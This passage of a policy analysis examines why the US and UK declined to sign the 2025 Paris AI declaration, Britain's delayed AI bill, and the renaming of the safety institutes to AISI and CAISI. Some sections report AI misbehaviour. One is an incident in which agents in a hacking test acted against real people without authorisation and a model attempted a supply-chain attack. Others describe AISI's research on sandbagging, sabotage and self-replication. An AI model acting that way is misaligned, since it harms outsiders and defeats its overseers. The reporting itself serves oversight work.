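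The reports may also be less independent of one another than they appear. Before the summit, Transformer had doubted that the Trump administration would sign, citing only the draft's emphasis on diversity, inclusivity and sustainability. Other journalists could have reached the same conclusion without inside information. Such guesswork is less likely to explain the Times's claim that Washington had asked for changes, or the Financial Times's account from an official at the talks.

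The disputed wording did not change between the January draft and the final text. If the United States did ask for changes, France either received the requests too late or chose to keep its wording even if that meant losing the American signature.

### Was the objection to AI safety or to the rest of the text?

The refusal could mean that Washington no longer wanted to make commitments on AI safety. Many people understood it that way, with good reason given Vance's speech. The University of Oxford's *Expert Comment* looked to the speech for insight into the refusal, and took its main thesis to be that the discussion of AI should turn from safety to opportunity. Keegan McBride of the Oxford Internet Institute told the Financial Times that the speech was a "180-degree turnaround" from the Biden administration. The revoked order, the missing experts and the reported demand to leave out existential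 risk are also consistent with this interpretation.

The Paris statement contained almost no safety commitments, so opposition to such commitments does not easily explain the US refusal to sign. Washington did not avoid any test, risk threshold or reporting duty by staying out. A government that wanted the summits to drop frontier risk could have welcomed the text, which praised Bletchley and Seoul but left out their warnings. CSIS observed that Vance and Macron agreed on playing down risk and promoting investment. None of the objections in the press concerned the statement's praise for the earlier summits.

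The rest of the text is a much more plausible reason for the refusal. On his first day in office, Trump had ordered the United States to leave the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization, and ordered an end to federal diversity, equity and inclusion programmes. Three weeks later, France asked his government to sign a statement that had "Inclusive and Sustainable" in its title and committed signatories to supporting gender equality and a dialogue on AI at the United Nations. By signing, the administration would have endorsed several things that it was dismantling at home.

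Another conflict, over misinformation, has received less attention. In the Prime Minister of Canada's text, the only risk that signatories promised to keep addressing was the risk to "information integrity". Vance considered government action against misinformation a form of censorship. He did not connect this view to the promise, but it is hard to see how he could have endorsed the promise about an hour after attacking the Digital Services Act, even if France had agreed to remove "inclusive" and "sustainable".

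A commentary in Worldcrunch argued that the problem was "the worldview" and not the language. The distinction matters less than it seems, because the declaration's title, the public interest platform and the energy observatory all reflected what France wanted from the summit. Diplomats could easily have changed the title, but a text acceptable to Washington would probably have needed a different programme.

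Part of the disagreement over Vance's speech comes from different meanings of "safety". According to the Unique Tokens copy of the Financial Times report, Elon Musk and other senior figures around Trump had attacked the Biden administration's "woke" concerns over AI safety, such as bias and misinformation. Vance gave similar examples when he mocked image generators that had shown George Washington as black and complained about content rules. People who worked on frontier risk thought he was dismissing their subject, but he may have been thinking at least as much about content moderation.

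The available evidence suggests that the content France had added was enough to explain the refusal, and Vance's speech shows that the US government had also moved safety well down its list of priorities. Nobody offered the United States a text closer to the Bletchley Declaration in February 2025, and it might have refused that too, given how strongly Vance opposed international rules for American companies.

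### What the administration said about frontier risk later in 2025

Vance did discuss the subject when asked directly. In May 2025 he told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, in which a race between AI developers may end with humans losing control. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of hand. Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on. He was evidently familiar with the idea of losing control of AI, but doubted whether one country could do anything about it alone.

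The White House published the action plan that Trump had ordered in January, *America's AI Action Plan*, on 23 July 2025. Most of it concerns faster innovation, data centres and exports, but the White House also wrote that the most powerful AI systems may soon pose new national security risks, such as cyberattacks and the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It wanted the government to be at the forefront of evaluating frontier models for these risks, and assigned the work to the US institute, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in partnership with the developers. To guard against biological weapons, the plan would also require institutions with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and verify their customers.

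These passages are close to what the United States had endorsed at Bletchley and Seoul, and are more specific in places. It is therefore hard to argue that the administration rejected frontier safety work altogether.

The plan offers much less on loss of control. The White House acknowledged that developers do not fully understand how their most advanced models work, and proposed research on interpretability (explaining a model's internal workings), control and robustness. But it presented unpredictability mainly as an obstacle to using AI in defence and other work where lives are at stake, and did not repeat the Seoul ministers' warning about models that evade human oversight.

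The plan also put on the record several complaints that unnamed sources had attributed to the Americans in Paris. The White House criticised AI governance efforts at the United Nations, the OECD, the G7 and other bodies. It wrote that too many of these favoured burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct that promoted cultural agendas at odds with American values, and that Chinese companies had influenced some of the efforts. It separately told the Commerce Department to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the government's voluntary guidelines on AI risk. The Paris statement had included a version of all three.

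The White House wrote the plan five months after the summit, so it cannot prove what officials thought in February. They may have taken frontier risk more seriously by July, after the new team had settled in and seen more capable models. The plan's complaints about international bodies are better evidence for February, because they match what journalists reported at the time. They suggest that Washington objected mostly to the forum in Paris and its wider agenda, and was more willing to deal with weapons and cyberattacks through its own agencies. Ó hÉigeartaigh, writing for RUSI just after the summit, had expected something similar. He advised against combining extreme risks with inclusion and other social questions in one process again, and thought a narrower effort focused on the most advanced models would win American support more easily.

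## Why did the United Kingdom decline to sign in Paris?

Keir Starmer sent his technology secretary, Peter Kyle, to Paris in his place. The British government, unlike the American one, explained its refusal to sign the same day, 11 February 2025. A government spokesman said that Britain agreed with much of the declaration but found too little "practical clarity" in it on global governance. He added that it did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security and the challenge AI poses to it", as City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement* reported.

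Downing Street also said that the declaration did not reflect Britain's "policy positions on opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025). It added that Britain would only ever sign up to initiatives in its national interest, which explains very little because any government could say the same of any text it signs or refuses.

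The UK government did not say which passages it objected to. Dawn's *UK, US refuse to sign AI declaration* (2025), citing a BBC report, noted that Downing Street had been unable to agree "all parts" of the text but had not specified which. Feryal Clark, the minister responsible for AI, was no more specific, saying there were areas "that we didn't quite agree with", according to Figueiredo and Hersey (2025) in *UK just 'didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says*.

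Lack of time alone does not explain Britain's decision not to sign. Starmer's spokesperson said on the Tuesday that discussions were continuing, according to a Reuters report carried by the website Teiss, and Macron said that countries could add their names in the hours after the summit.

### Do the reasons fit the text?

Britain's complaint about national security is accurate. The Paris statement does not mention weapons or loss of human control. The Seoul Ministerial Statement mentions both, so Britain could have offered France wording that had already been agreed.

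The complaint about governance is harder to assess because it could mean two opposite things. The signatories had supported work at the United Nations and noted discussions elsewhere without settling which body would do what. Britain may have wanted a clearer division of the work. But a government that wanted less international regulation, or a smaller role for the UN, could have used the same polite phrase, and its position would have been much closer to Washington's.

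Vagueness can't fully explain Britain's decision either. The Bletchley Declaration, which Britain had promoted, was also loosely worded, and governments often sign vague texts.

The word "opportunity" has had less attention than "security". The Standard reported that Starmer had promised in January to be "pro-growth and pro-innovation on regulation" and to let companies test their products in Britain before the government regulated them. Downing Street may therefore have thought the declaration too cautious. But Pinsent Masons' *Paris AI summit signals pivot from safety to adoption* pointed out that the signatories' priorities included making AI innovation thrive, and it is unclear what more Britain wanted on opportunity.

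Some commentators accepted the official account. Law Gazette wrote that Britain and the United States had refused "apparently for contrary reasons", with Britain finding the text too woolly. CSIS also thought the two governments' reasons were very different. Both relied on the spokesman's statement for Britain's reasons, so they add little independent support to it.

### What ministers told Parliament

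Members of both Houses sought more detail over the next five months. On 12 February a peer asked in writing whether the government intended to suggest amendments to the declaration. Two weeks later Lord Vallance, the science minister, repeated the spokesman's two reasons and named no amendment. The exchange appears in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records.

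On 7 March, Clark said that Britain had "worked hard to agree text" balancing opportunity with security but had not reached agreement on every part, according to Parallel Parliament. Her answer is the best evidence that British negotiators tried to change the declaration, though she did not say what they had asked for.

In the House of Lords on 29 April, Baroness Kramer, a Liberal Democrat, asked which words the government had wanted removed. According to Parallel Parliament, Vallance offered to write to her with "the precise details", then praised the work of the AI Security Institute, which the government had renamed in February. In July the Earl of Effingham, a Conservative, asked why Britain had refused to sign, during questions on AI and the news media. Baroness Twycross, the minister who answered, was responsible for gambling and heritage. She also promised a letter, according to Parallel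 Parliament.

In that letter, dated 24 July, Twycross (2025) gave the same two reasons in almost the same words the spokesman had used in February, and again did not identify a passage.

The consistency of the government's explanation counts slightly in its favour, since an excuse improvised on the day might have changed under questioning. It could also mean that departments kept copying approved wording. If Britain had proposed particular sentences on national security, ministers had a good reason to say so, because it would have answered the charge that they were following the Americans. But governments often keep their negotiating positions private, especially when they want to stay on good terms with the other side, and both Vallance and Clark stressed that Britain was a very close partner of France on AI.

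### What Britain did sign

Ministers also stressed that Britain had signed other agreements in Paris. Clark listed texts on sustainability, cybersecurity and AI's effect on the workforce, while Twycross mentioned only the first two.

The sustainability agreement was the French-led Coalition for Sustainable AI. The French Ministry of Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025) reports 91 partners, including 37 technology companies, and lists ten supporting governments: Chile, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Kenya, Morocco, Norway, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The United States is not among them. The partners want researchers and companies to study AI's environmental effects, such as its use of electricity and water, as seriously as they study its security or ethics. Joining required no binding or financial commitment,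 according to Data Center Dynamics' *Data center operators, suppliers, and chip designers form coalition for sustainable AI*.

The cybersecurity text was probably *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025), a joint risk analysis that France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, published for the summit. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre co-signed it, as did its counterparts in Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, South Korea and several other countries. If ministers meant this text, they were referring to a technical paper by specialist agencies, not a promise by political leaders.

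Neither signature required much of Britain, but joining the coalition is still some evidence that London did not simply copy Washington. "Sustainable" was reportedly one of the words that put the Americans off the declaration, and Britain joined a French project with that word in its title.

### The suspicion that London was following Washington

Many people assumed from the start that Britain had refused in order to avoid a breach with the new Trump administration, and the order of events encouraged that view. American objections to the wording became public first. On Monday 10 February, Kyle told Politico that Britain was still "in negotiations" and engaging fully with the French, and called the United States an "unignorable force", City AM reported. Reports then circulated that Britain would not sign, according to The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign ‘inclusive’ AI declaration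 at summit*, and on Tuesday neither country signed.

In the weeks before the Paris summit, a minister told a peer in HM Treasury's *FST letter on AI governance* that Britain would play a key part in it. If the government already had deep objections to the French plans, it had not expressed them.

A Downing Street spokesman denied that Britain was following the United States, saying, "This isn't about the US." The next morning, Sky News asked Alex Norris, the communities minister, whether Britain had sided with the American administration. He replied that the government decides according to "what's best for the British people", LBC reported.

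Downing Street also said that it was "not aware of the US reasons or position". This is hard to believe if taken literally, because the press had been reporting the American objections since Monday and Kyle had been asked about them. The spokesperson may have meant only that Washington had not formally notified London. Even then, Britain could have followed the American decision without knowing the reasons for it.

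Britain had obvious reasons to stay close to Washington. Pinsent Masons, a law firm whose lawyers attended the summit, noted that Labour was trying to repair relations with the EU while positioning Britain to benefit from Trump's changes to trade policy. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* reports that many saw the refusal as an about-turn by Labour, and that the press linked the change of direction to hopes of avoiding American tariffs. According to the University of Oxford, its own Tasioulas attributed the refusal to strategic alignment with the United States and an existing preference for lighter regulation. Pinsent Masons also discussed a later technology deal between the two governments that covers the adoption of AI, but good relations afterwards don't show why Britain declined to sign in February.

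All of this is evidence of a motive, but it does not include an American request to Britain or an official saying privately that Washington was the reason. Other allies with similar interests signed the Paris statement. Canada did so while Trump was threatening it with tariffs, and Japan, South Korea and Australia signed too. Fear of offending Washington evidently did not stop these governments, although Britain may have thought it had more to gain by not signing than they did.

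### The AI bill that kept moving

The best evidence that American opinion affected British AI policy is the delay of Labour's planned AI bill. The bill was to require companies to submit their large language models to AISI for testing, which they did only voluntarily. Ministers expected to introduce it soon after winning the July 2024 election, and then before Christmas, but in early 2025 they postponed it until at least the summer. City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays* cited three Labour sources for the delay and said ministers did not want to discourage investment, particularly by American technology firms. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* attributed the delay to fear of a backlash from the Trump administration.

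These accounts are not fully independent. Lewis Silkin's *UK government expected to delay AI bill to align with the US* (2025) and TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill to Appease Trump* both trace the story to The Guardian's anonymous Labour sources, and the other two probably drew on the same report. Still, Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons technology committee, took the story seriously enough to voice concern publicly.

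Vallance told the Lords in April that the government remained committed to legislation and would begin a consultation later in the year. He described a narrow bill on almost exactly the same subject as the Bletchley Declaration. It would cover only the most advanced models, including any future artificial general intelligence, while existing regulators would continue to deal with AI in their own fields.

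After protests from artists, Kyle changed the plan again and decided on a broader bill that would also cover copyright, which meant waiting for the next parliamentary session, probably after May 2026, according to Board Stewardship's *UK Delays AI Rules In Favour Of Comprehensive Legislation*. In November 2025 a minister could give no date for the consultation and promised only to keep Parliament informed. A peer complained that Labour had adopted the previous government's "wait and see" policy, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation*.

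By the following summer, ministers sounded less interested in passing any law. On 23 June 2026, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, said in the Lords that voluntary commitments had failed and asked whether it was time for binding international obligations. Baroness Lloyd of Effra answered that Britain largely regulated AI sector by sector, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

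Washington does not fully explain the delay. Copyright was a domestic dispute, and some ministers doubted the merits of general AI laws. Kanishka Narayan, a later AI minister, told a parliamentary committee that governments regulate better when they can name the particular harm that concerns them, and that data protection, equality and human rights law already applied to AI developers, according to UK Parliament records. Twycross gave another reason in her July 2025 letter, writing that British legislation "must fit within a broader global approach to AI security". Such an approach could take a very long time to agree, and the government had recently declined to sign one global text, the Paris declaration, because it was unclear about governance.

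The postponement makes it more plausible that ministers considered American reactions in Paris, since they were weighing those reactions in another AI decision within weeks. It does not establish that those reactions determined whether the United Kingdom signed.

### What would tell the explanations apart?

The official reasons and the wish to stay close to Washington lead to different expectations about what else Britain did, or would have done.

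| Question | If the official reasons decided it | If Washington decided it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Britain propose wording on security or governance? | Yes, and France refused it | Not necessarily | Clark says Britain worked to agree text; no minister has named a proposal |
| Would Britain have signed if the United States had? | Only if the text improved | Yes | Untested in Paris |
| Would Britain join projects the United States stayed out of? | Yes, if it liked the content | Only minor ones | It joined the Coalition for Sustainable AI |
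| Would Britain press on with its own rules for frontier AI? | Probably | No, if Washington might object | Ministers repeatedly postponed the bill |

Only the question about British proposals has a definite answer that somebody already knows. The answer would be in the negotiating papers in London and Paris, and in the letter Vallance promised Kramer, if it included the details he offered. The known drafts don't help much, because France changed almost nothing between 30 January and the summit. That is consistent with France rejecting British wording, but also with Britain proposing none.

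No one can be certain whether Britain would have signed in Paris if the United States had. The closest test came a year later, when both governments signed the New Delhi declaration. If that declaration was no stronger than the Paris one on security and governance, Britain's stated reasons are harder to accept as the full explanation for not signing in Paris.

The coalition and the bill suggest different explanations for Britain's refusal to sign, but both are weak evidence. Britain could join an obscure environmental coalition without anyone in Washington noticing, whereas signing the leaders' declaration after Vance's speech would have publicly aligned it with Macron, the EU and China. And a government could sincerely want stronger language on security in an international text while doubting that it should legislate first at home.

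The two explanations are compatible. Britain may have thought the text poor and still been willing to sign it to keep good relations with France, as governments often do. Refusing alone would have been a conspicuous snub to Macron. Once the Americans were refusing too, staying out would do much less diplomatic harm, and signing would do more. On this account, the official reasons are true, and Britain acted on them because of what Washington did. This fits the evidence better than either explanation alone, though nothing made public proves it.

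### Did refusing damage Britain's credibility?

On the day the UK declined to sign, Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, said the government risked "undercutting its hard-won credibility" as a leader in safe and trustworthy AI (*UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility*, 2025). Dudfield was mainly worried about misinformation, and wanted governments to stop leaving technology companies to decide how to label and handle misleading AI-generated content. His criticism is fairer than it might seem to people who care mostly about frontier AI, because information integrity was the one risk that the Paris signatories had promised to keep addressing.

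Pinsent Masons had a narrower concern, that refusing to sign "without explaining clearly why" could weaken Britain's claim to set the standard for others after it had launched the summits and pioneered the safety testing of AI models. This criticism is harder to rebut than Full Fact's, because the government could have addressed it by publishing its objections and never did. In the Lords, Clement-Jones asked whether a government that had hosted Bletchley and signed at Seoul was now "going backwards". Vallance said it most certainly was not, and pointed to AISI's testing of new models and its links with similar bodies abroad.

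A good reply to these critics is that a government worried about catastrophic risks had little reason to sign a text that left them out. The Future of Life Institute had urged countries not to sign. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who was dismayed by the summit, said the leaked text made only the most cursory reference to the aims of Bletchley. According to RUSI, he also quoted Kyle as saying that losing control of advanced AI systems "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs". Someone who believes that could reasonably refuse to treat the Paris statement as the successor to Bletchley.

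But a refusal on those grounds is convincing only if the government asks for something stronger, in the negotiations or at home. Britain has not shown that it did so in Paris. At home it kept AISI and had recently issued a code of practice on AI cybersecurity, which Pinsent Masons took as a sign that the refusal might be more a signal to trade partners than a major change of policy. But it also postponed the one measure that would have obliged companies to let AISI test their models. The postponement is better evidence of how seriously Britain took the risks than the missing signature, because that measure would have created a legal duty and the declaration would not.

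## What changed when the AI safety institutes were renamed?

On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended, Peter Kyle renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, keeping the initials AISI. He announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference, a yearly gathering of defence and foreign ministers, and promised that the institute's work "won't change". The Trump administration renamed the American institute that June and gave a very different explanation. AISI has since published enough to test Kyle's promise.

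### What Kyle announced

In a press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the government said the new name would reflect AISI's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. AISI would get a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, partly on the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images. It would also assess frontier models with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research arm, and draw on the National Cyber Security Centre.

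The same day, Kyle announced a partnership with Anthropic under the government's new Sovereign AI unit, mostly about using AI in public services and science. Some coverage treated it as part of the renaming, though the unit was separate from AISI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company looked forward to exploring how its assistant, Claude, could help government agencies improve public services, and that it would continue to work closely with AISI.

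The government put bias and freedom of speech outside AISI's remit. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle described AISI's staff as scientists who were not there to decide "what counts as bias or discrimination". Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the Commons technology committee that his department dealt with those matters elsewhere. He mentioned the Fairness Innovation Challenge and the department's work on AI assurance, which aims to ensure that organisations adopt AI responsibly. He did not say whether either would test frontier models for bias.

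These exclusions would have pleased the US government. Vance had attacked content rules in Paris three days before Kyle spoke, and on the day of Kyle's speech Vance told the same conference that European governments were suppressing free speech. Kyle also assured his audience that AISI's tests were not a "barrier to market access" and praised American companies for taking security risks seriously. No minister said that the Americans had asked for the change, and the British government could have had its own reasons for keeping a testing body out of arguments about speech.

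The government was less clear about loss of control, which the press release left out. But in Munich, Kyle said that AISI's staff "want to understand how AI could undermine human control", and in his letter he warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* ran the heading "AI Safety Is Dead, Long Live AI Security" and reported that AISI would now devote itself to countering cyber threats, which was wrong even at the time.

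Kyle narrowed the institute's remit, at least on paper, though official accounts conflicted on whether it had changed. When Sunak's government launched the institute in November 2023, it promised to explore every kind of risk, from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. AISI's director, Beaumont (2025), wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that the institute had "shifted to a clearer, more focused remit". But in a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) claimed that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on", and AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, said much the same.

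### AISI's research before and after

In practice, much of the narrowing happened before the institute was renamed. In November 2024, Ilott and Leung, then its director and chief technology officer, described its work in *Our First Year*. Its tests covered cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous agents, the safeguards on models, and effects on society. By "effects on society" they seem to have meant things like whether a model could persuade and manipulate large numbers of people. They did not mention bias or discrimination.

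The AI Security Institute lists the posts it has published about its work since February 2024, which makes a rough comparison possible.

| Subject | Before the renaming | After the renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks and weapons | Tests of leading models for cyber, chemical and biological capabilities | Simulated attacks on company networks; safeguards for biological AI models |
| Loss of control and alignment | Tests of autonomous agents; plans for structured arguments that a model is safe | Tests for self-replication, sabotage and hidden abilities; research on monitoring AI agents; a fund for alignment research |
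| Crime | None | Fraud and cybercrime; child sexual abuse material |
| Effects on people and society | Whether people want human-like AI; grants for research on society-wide risks | Political persuasion; chatbots as a source for voters; flattery by chatbots; productivity at work |
| Bias and discrimination | None | None |

The list is good evidence that AISI has not stopped working on loss of control. It is an imperfect measure, though, because AISI keeps much of its research private and a post can describe anything from a large experiment to a new partnership.

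AISI's work on that subject grew. In April 2025 it released RepliBench, a set of tests for whether a model can copy itself without human help, which was one of the dangers ministers had described at Seoul. Later that year it tested three of Anthropic's Claude models for misalignment, including one the company had not yet released. It also compared ten ways of detecting "sandbagging", in which a model hides its abilities during a test. In 2026 it examined whether models would sabotage AI safety research, and whether AI systems will become harder for people to oversee as the systems improve.

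AISI also began funding outside research through its Alignment Project. At the project's launch, AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, warned that misaligned systems "could act in ways beyond our ability to control", Greenberg reported. By February 2026 the project had £27 million, some of it from partners outside the British government, and was funding 60 pieces of research.

The new name probably had little to do with this growth, since models had become capable enough to make such tests worthwhile. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that the best models succeeded more than 40% of the time on software tasks that take a person an hour, compared with under 5% in late 2023. Although the renaming could have stopped this research, the institute continued it.

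An incident in 2026 shows why "security" is an awkward label for loss of control. During a routine test of hacking ability at AISI, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI published an incident report, and in October it explained why one model, Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on). By then it had also found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. Security usually means protection against criminals or hostile states, but neither was behind this incident. AISI investigated the behaviour as an alignment failure, a description the old AI Safety Institute would also have used.

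The episode also counts against AISI in one respect, because AISI exists to prevent this sort of harm and had exposed outsiders to it. As of 1 October, it still described security work on its testing systems as unfinished.

Research on social effects also continued, although little in the press release suggested it would. Beaumont reported that AISI's study of AI persuasion had more than 76,000 participants, and *Science* published it in December 2025. In April 2025, AISI went ahead with 20 grants for research on society-wide risks, for which it had invited applications under its old name. Much of this work is obviously connected to democracy and public opinion, so ministers could easily call it a security matter. Discrimination, which has no such connection, lost the most from Kyle's announcement.

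The change may not have ended much work on bias in practice, because AISI was publishing so little on it. But Kyle excluded a subject that had previously been only a low priority. A researcher at the institute who wanted to test whether a frontier model treats job applicants differently by race could once have cited the founding announcement in support, but would now have to explain why Kyle's statement doesn't rule the test out.

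### Staff, money and powers

AISI is considerably larger than it was before the renaming. It had just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024. Two years later it had about 100 employees, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) reports over a hundred technical experts in October. These figures count slightly different groups of people, but the growth is clear. AISI had tested 16 models by November 2024 and more than 30 by the end of 2025.

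The government also gave AISI more money. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported in June 2025 that AISI would get £240 million out of £2 billion for AI. According to Wired-Gov's *Spending Review 2025* (2025), the £2 billion covers the four years from 2026-27 to 2029-30. If AISI's share covers the same period, it averages about £60 million a year.

In October 2026 the government added more, in a package set out in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). It is easy to overstate how much of this was for AISI. At the end of November the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) referred to another £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. AISI's part was £120 million, or roughly a quarter. Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, listed the other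 security items:

- £165 million for biosecurity, including a new laboratory
- £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure
- £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield"
- £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit
- £24 million for cyber security in public services

Together with AISI's money, these come to £479 million, so they probably account for nearly all of the £500 million. One of them, the National Agentic Security Unit, is meant to detect and respond to AI systems that operate outside their intended controls. The Treasury was funding this separate unit to deal with loss of control less than two years after a press release on AI security that didn't mention the risk.

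AISI did not get the legal powers that Labour had planned for it. Ilott and Leung wrote in November 2024 that the government intended to put the institute on a statutory footing, and called this "a critical step" towards the power and independence it needed. When an MP asked about such powers in July 2025, five months after the renaming, Clark (2025) replied in *AI Security Institute* that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems at the point of use. When a peer asked about binding functions that October, Lloyd (2025) described the institute's commitment to scientific research in *AI Security Institute*.

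As of May 2026, AISI still had no regulatory power, and companies did not tell it how they trained their top models, according to The Star. It has found that a model will help someone make anthrax, but it can't stop a company from releasing such a model. The Labour MP Anneliese Dodds complained in the Commons that month that AISI's testing had not prevented Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, from producing more than three million sexualised images, according to Westminster Brief. She concluded that Britain should review its voluntary approach. Critics of the new name might instead take the case as proof that AISI had neglected social harms, but Dodds's conclusion is better because an institute with a broader remit and no powers would not have stopped Grok either.

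After Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026, he broke up the science department and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, according to the government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*. Lionel Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, warned that such reorganisations take twelve months, "an eternity in AI", according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*. The minister, Ruth Anderson, replied that AI now had its own minister attending Cabinet.

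The senior staff changed as well. Leung gave up her full-time post as chief technology officer in September for personal reasons and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). By November AISI had two new directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, whose names appear on its *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Such turnover matters more at AISI than at most public bodies because its staff are hard to replace. AISI pays most of them no more than £145,000 a year, and many turned down far more from AI companies.

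### The American institute becomes CAISI

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that censorship and regulation had been passed off as national security for too long, and said they would no longer limit innovators. His complaint fits the Biden administration's general AI policy better than it fits the institute, which wrote voluntary guidelines and tested models with their makers' agreement.

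The Commerce Department gave CAISI many familiar duties, such as making voluntary agreements with developers, helping write guidelines, and testing models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It also gave CAISI duties with a more national purpose, which were to check foreign AI systems for hidden backdoors and covert influence and to represent American interests abroad against burdensome regulation of American technology. The department did not list loss of control among the risks.

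Kyle had mostly narrowed AISI's remit, though he also added a team on crime. Lutnick gave CAISI the job of promoting the industry whose products it tests. Those two jobs can conflict, for example if CAISI found that a leading American model was dangerous while American diplomats were arguing that foreign governments had no need to regulate it. The conflict may never become serious.

CAISI still tests models, but its published work has shifted towards Chinese ones. AISI's list includes two joint evaluations with the Americans from late 2024, before either institute was renamed. They tested two American models, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, before release. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models that found them weaker than American rivals and easier to hijack. The joint evaluation that AISI lists from 2026 covers Kimi K3, another Chinese model.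 The two institutes found it worse at hacking than the leading closed American models.

CAISI may be testing American models without publishing the results, since governments often keep results private. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public and gave it to selected testers. According to The Star, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access, which suggests that at least one American agency had it too. A comparison with Chinese models is also useful safety work if those are the models that anybody can download.

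CAISI's main weakness is its small size. The Star put its funding for 2026 at about $10 million. AISI's average of £60 million a year would be about eight times as much, from a country with a far smaller economy and no comparable AI industry. The White House's July 2025 action plan had given CAISI an important role, but $10 million does not pay for much frontier testing. In May 2026 the administration was considering rules for vetting models, similar in some ways to the British approach, which would give CAISI, or whoever did the vetting, much more work.

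### "Safety" or "security"?

Most defenders of the British name change argued that it made the institute's purpose clearer. By early 2025, "safety" could mean preventing an AI system from helping a terrorist make a weapon or from giving an offensive answer. Kyle said the new name matched what most people would expect such an institute to do.

A better argument than public expectations for leaving bias out of AISI's work is that deciding whether a model is biased often means deciding what fairness requires, and people disagree about that along political lines. If AISI published a judgement on whether a chatbot was unfair to conservatives, and a month later warned that the same chatbot could help someone make anthrax, anyone who thought the first judgement partisan would have a reason to doubt the second. Whether instructions for making anthrax would work is a much less political question,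 and an institute that sticks to such questions can be useful to governments that agree on little else.

But AISI hasn't entirely stuck to neutral subjects, since it studies political persuasion and what chatbots tell voters. Ministers also decided that fraud is a serious enough harm for AISI to work on and discrimination is not, which is a judgment about whose problems matter most rather than a scientific finding. It could still be a sensible choice, because Britain has equality law and regulators to enforce it, but had nobody else to test whether a model could help make a biological weapon.

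The AI Now Institute, an American research group often critical of the industry, had a different worry. Its chief AI scientist, Khlaaf (2025), saw AISI's work with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to the use of frontier AI in defence and national security. She argued that these models are themselves a danger there, because attackers can exploit them and extract sensitive training data. She welcomed the possibility that AISI would investigate this, but feared that superficial checks "under the banner of security" would clear the systems for use before they were ready. She also wanted evaluators kept apart from partnerships with industry.

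So far AISI has not endorsed any model as safe. Ilott and Leung had already written that it never does, and by May 2026 it had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. Khlaaf's point about independence is stronger. Since the renaming, AISI has signed or deepened partnerships with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI, and it depends on such companies for early access to their models. A company that disliked its findings could stop cooperating. That was equally true in 2024, so the new name did not cause the problem, but the government has left AISI in this position two years longer than it planned.

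Another argument for a narrow remit is that it helps an institute survive a change of government, and the American case supports this fairly well. Trump could have closed the institute when he revoked Biden's order on AI. Instead, his administration removed "safety", a word it disliked, from the institute's name and within two months gave it more work. The institute would probably have lost some of its staff and much of its testing if it could only have been called a safety institute.

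The argument is less convincing for Britain. Labour took over the institute from the Conservatives in July 2024, kept its old name, and by that November was planning to give it legal powers, three months before Kyle went to Munich. Burnham kept it too, but he leads the same party as Starmer. If the new name protected AISI from anything, it was from losing Washington's cooperation, because the word "safety" had become a liability there. The joint test of Kimi K3 shows that this cooperation survived, though it might also have survived under the old name. An Act of Parliament would protect AISI much better than a name against a future government that wanted to close it, but Labour has not passed one.

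## Which promises from Bletchley and Seoul were carried out?

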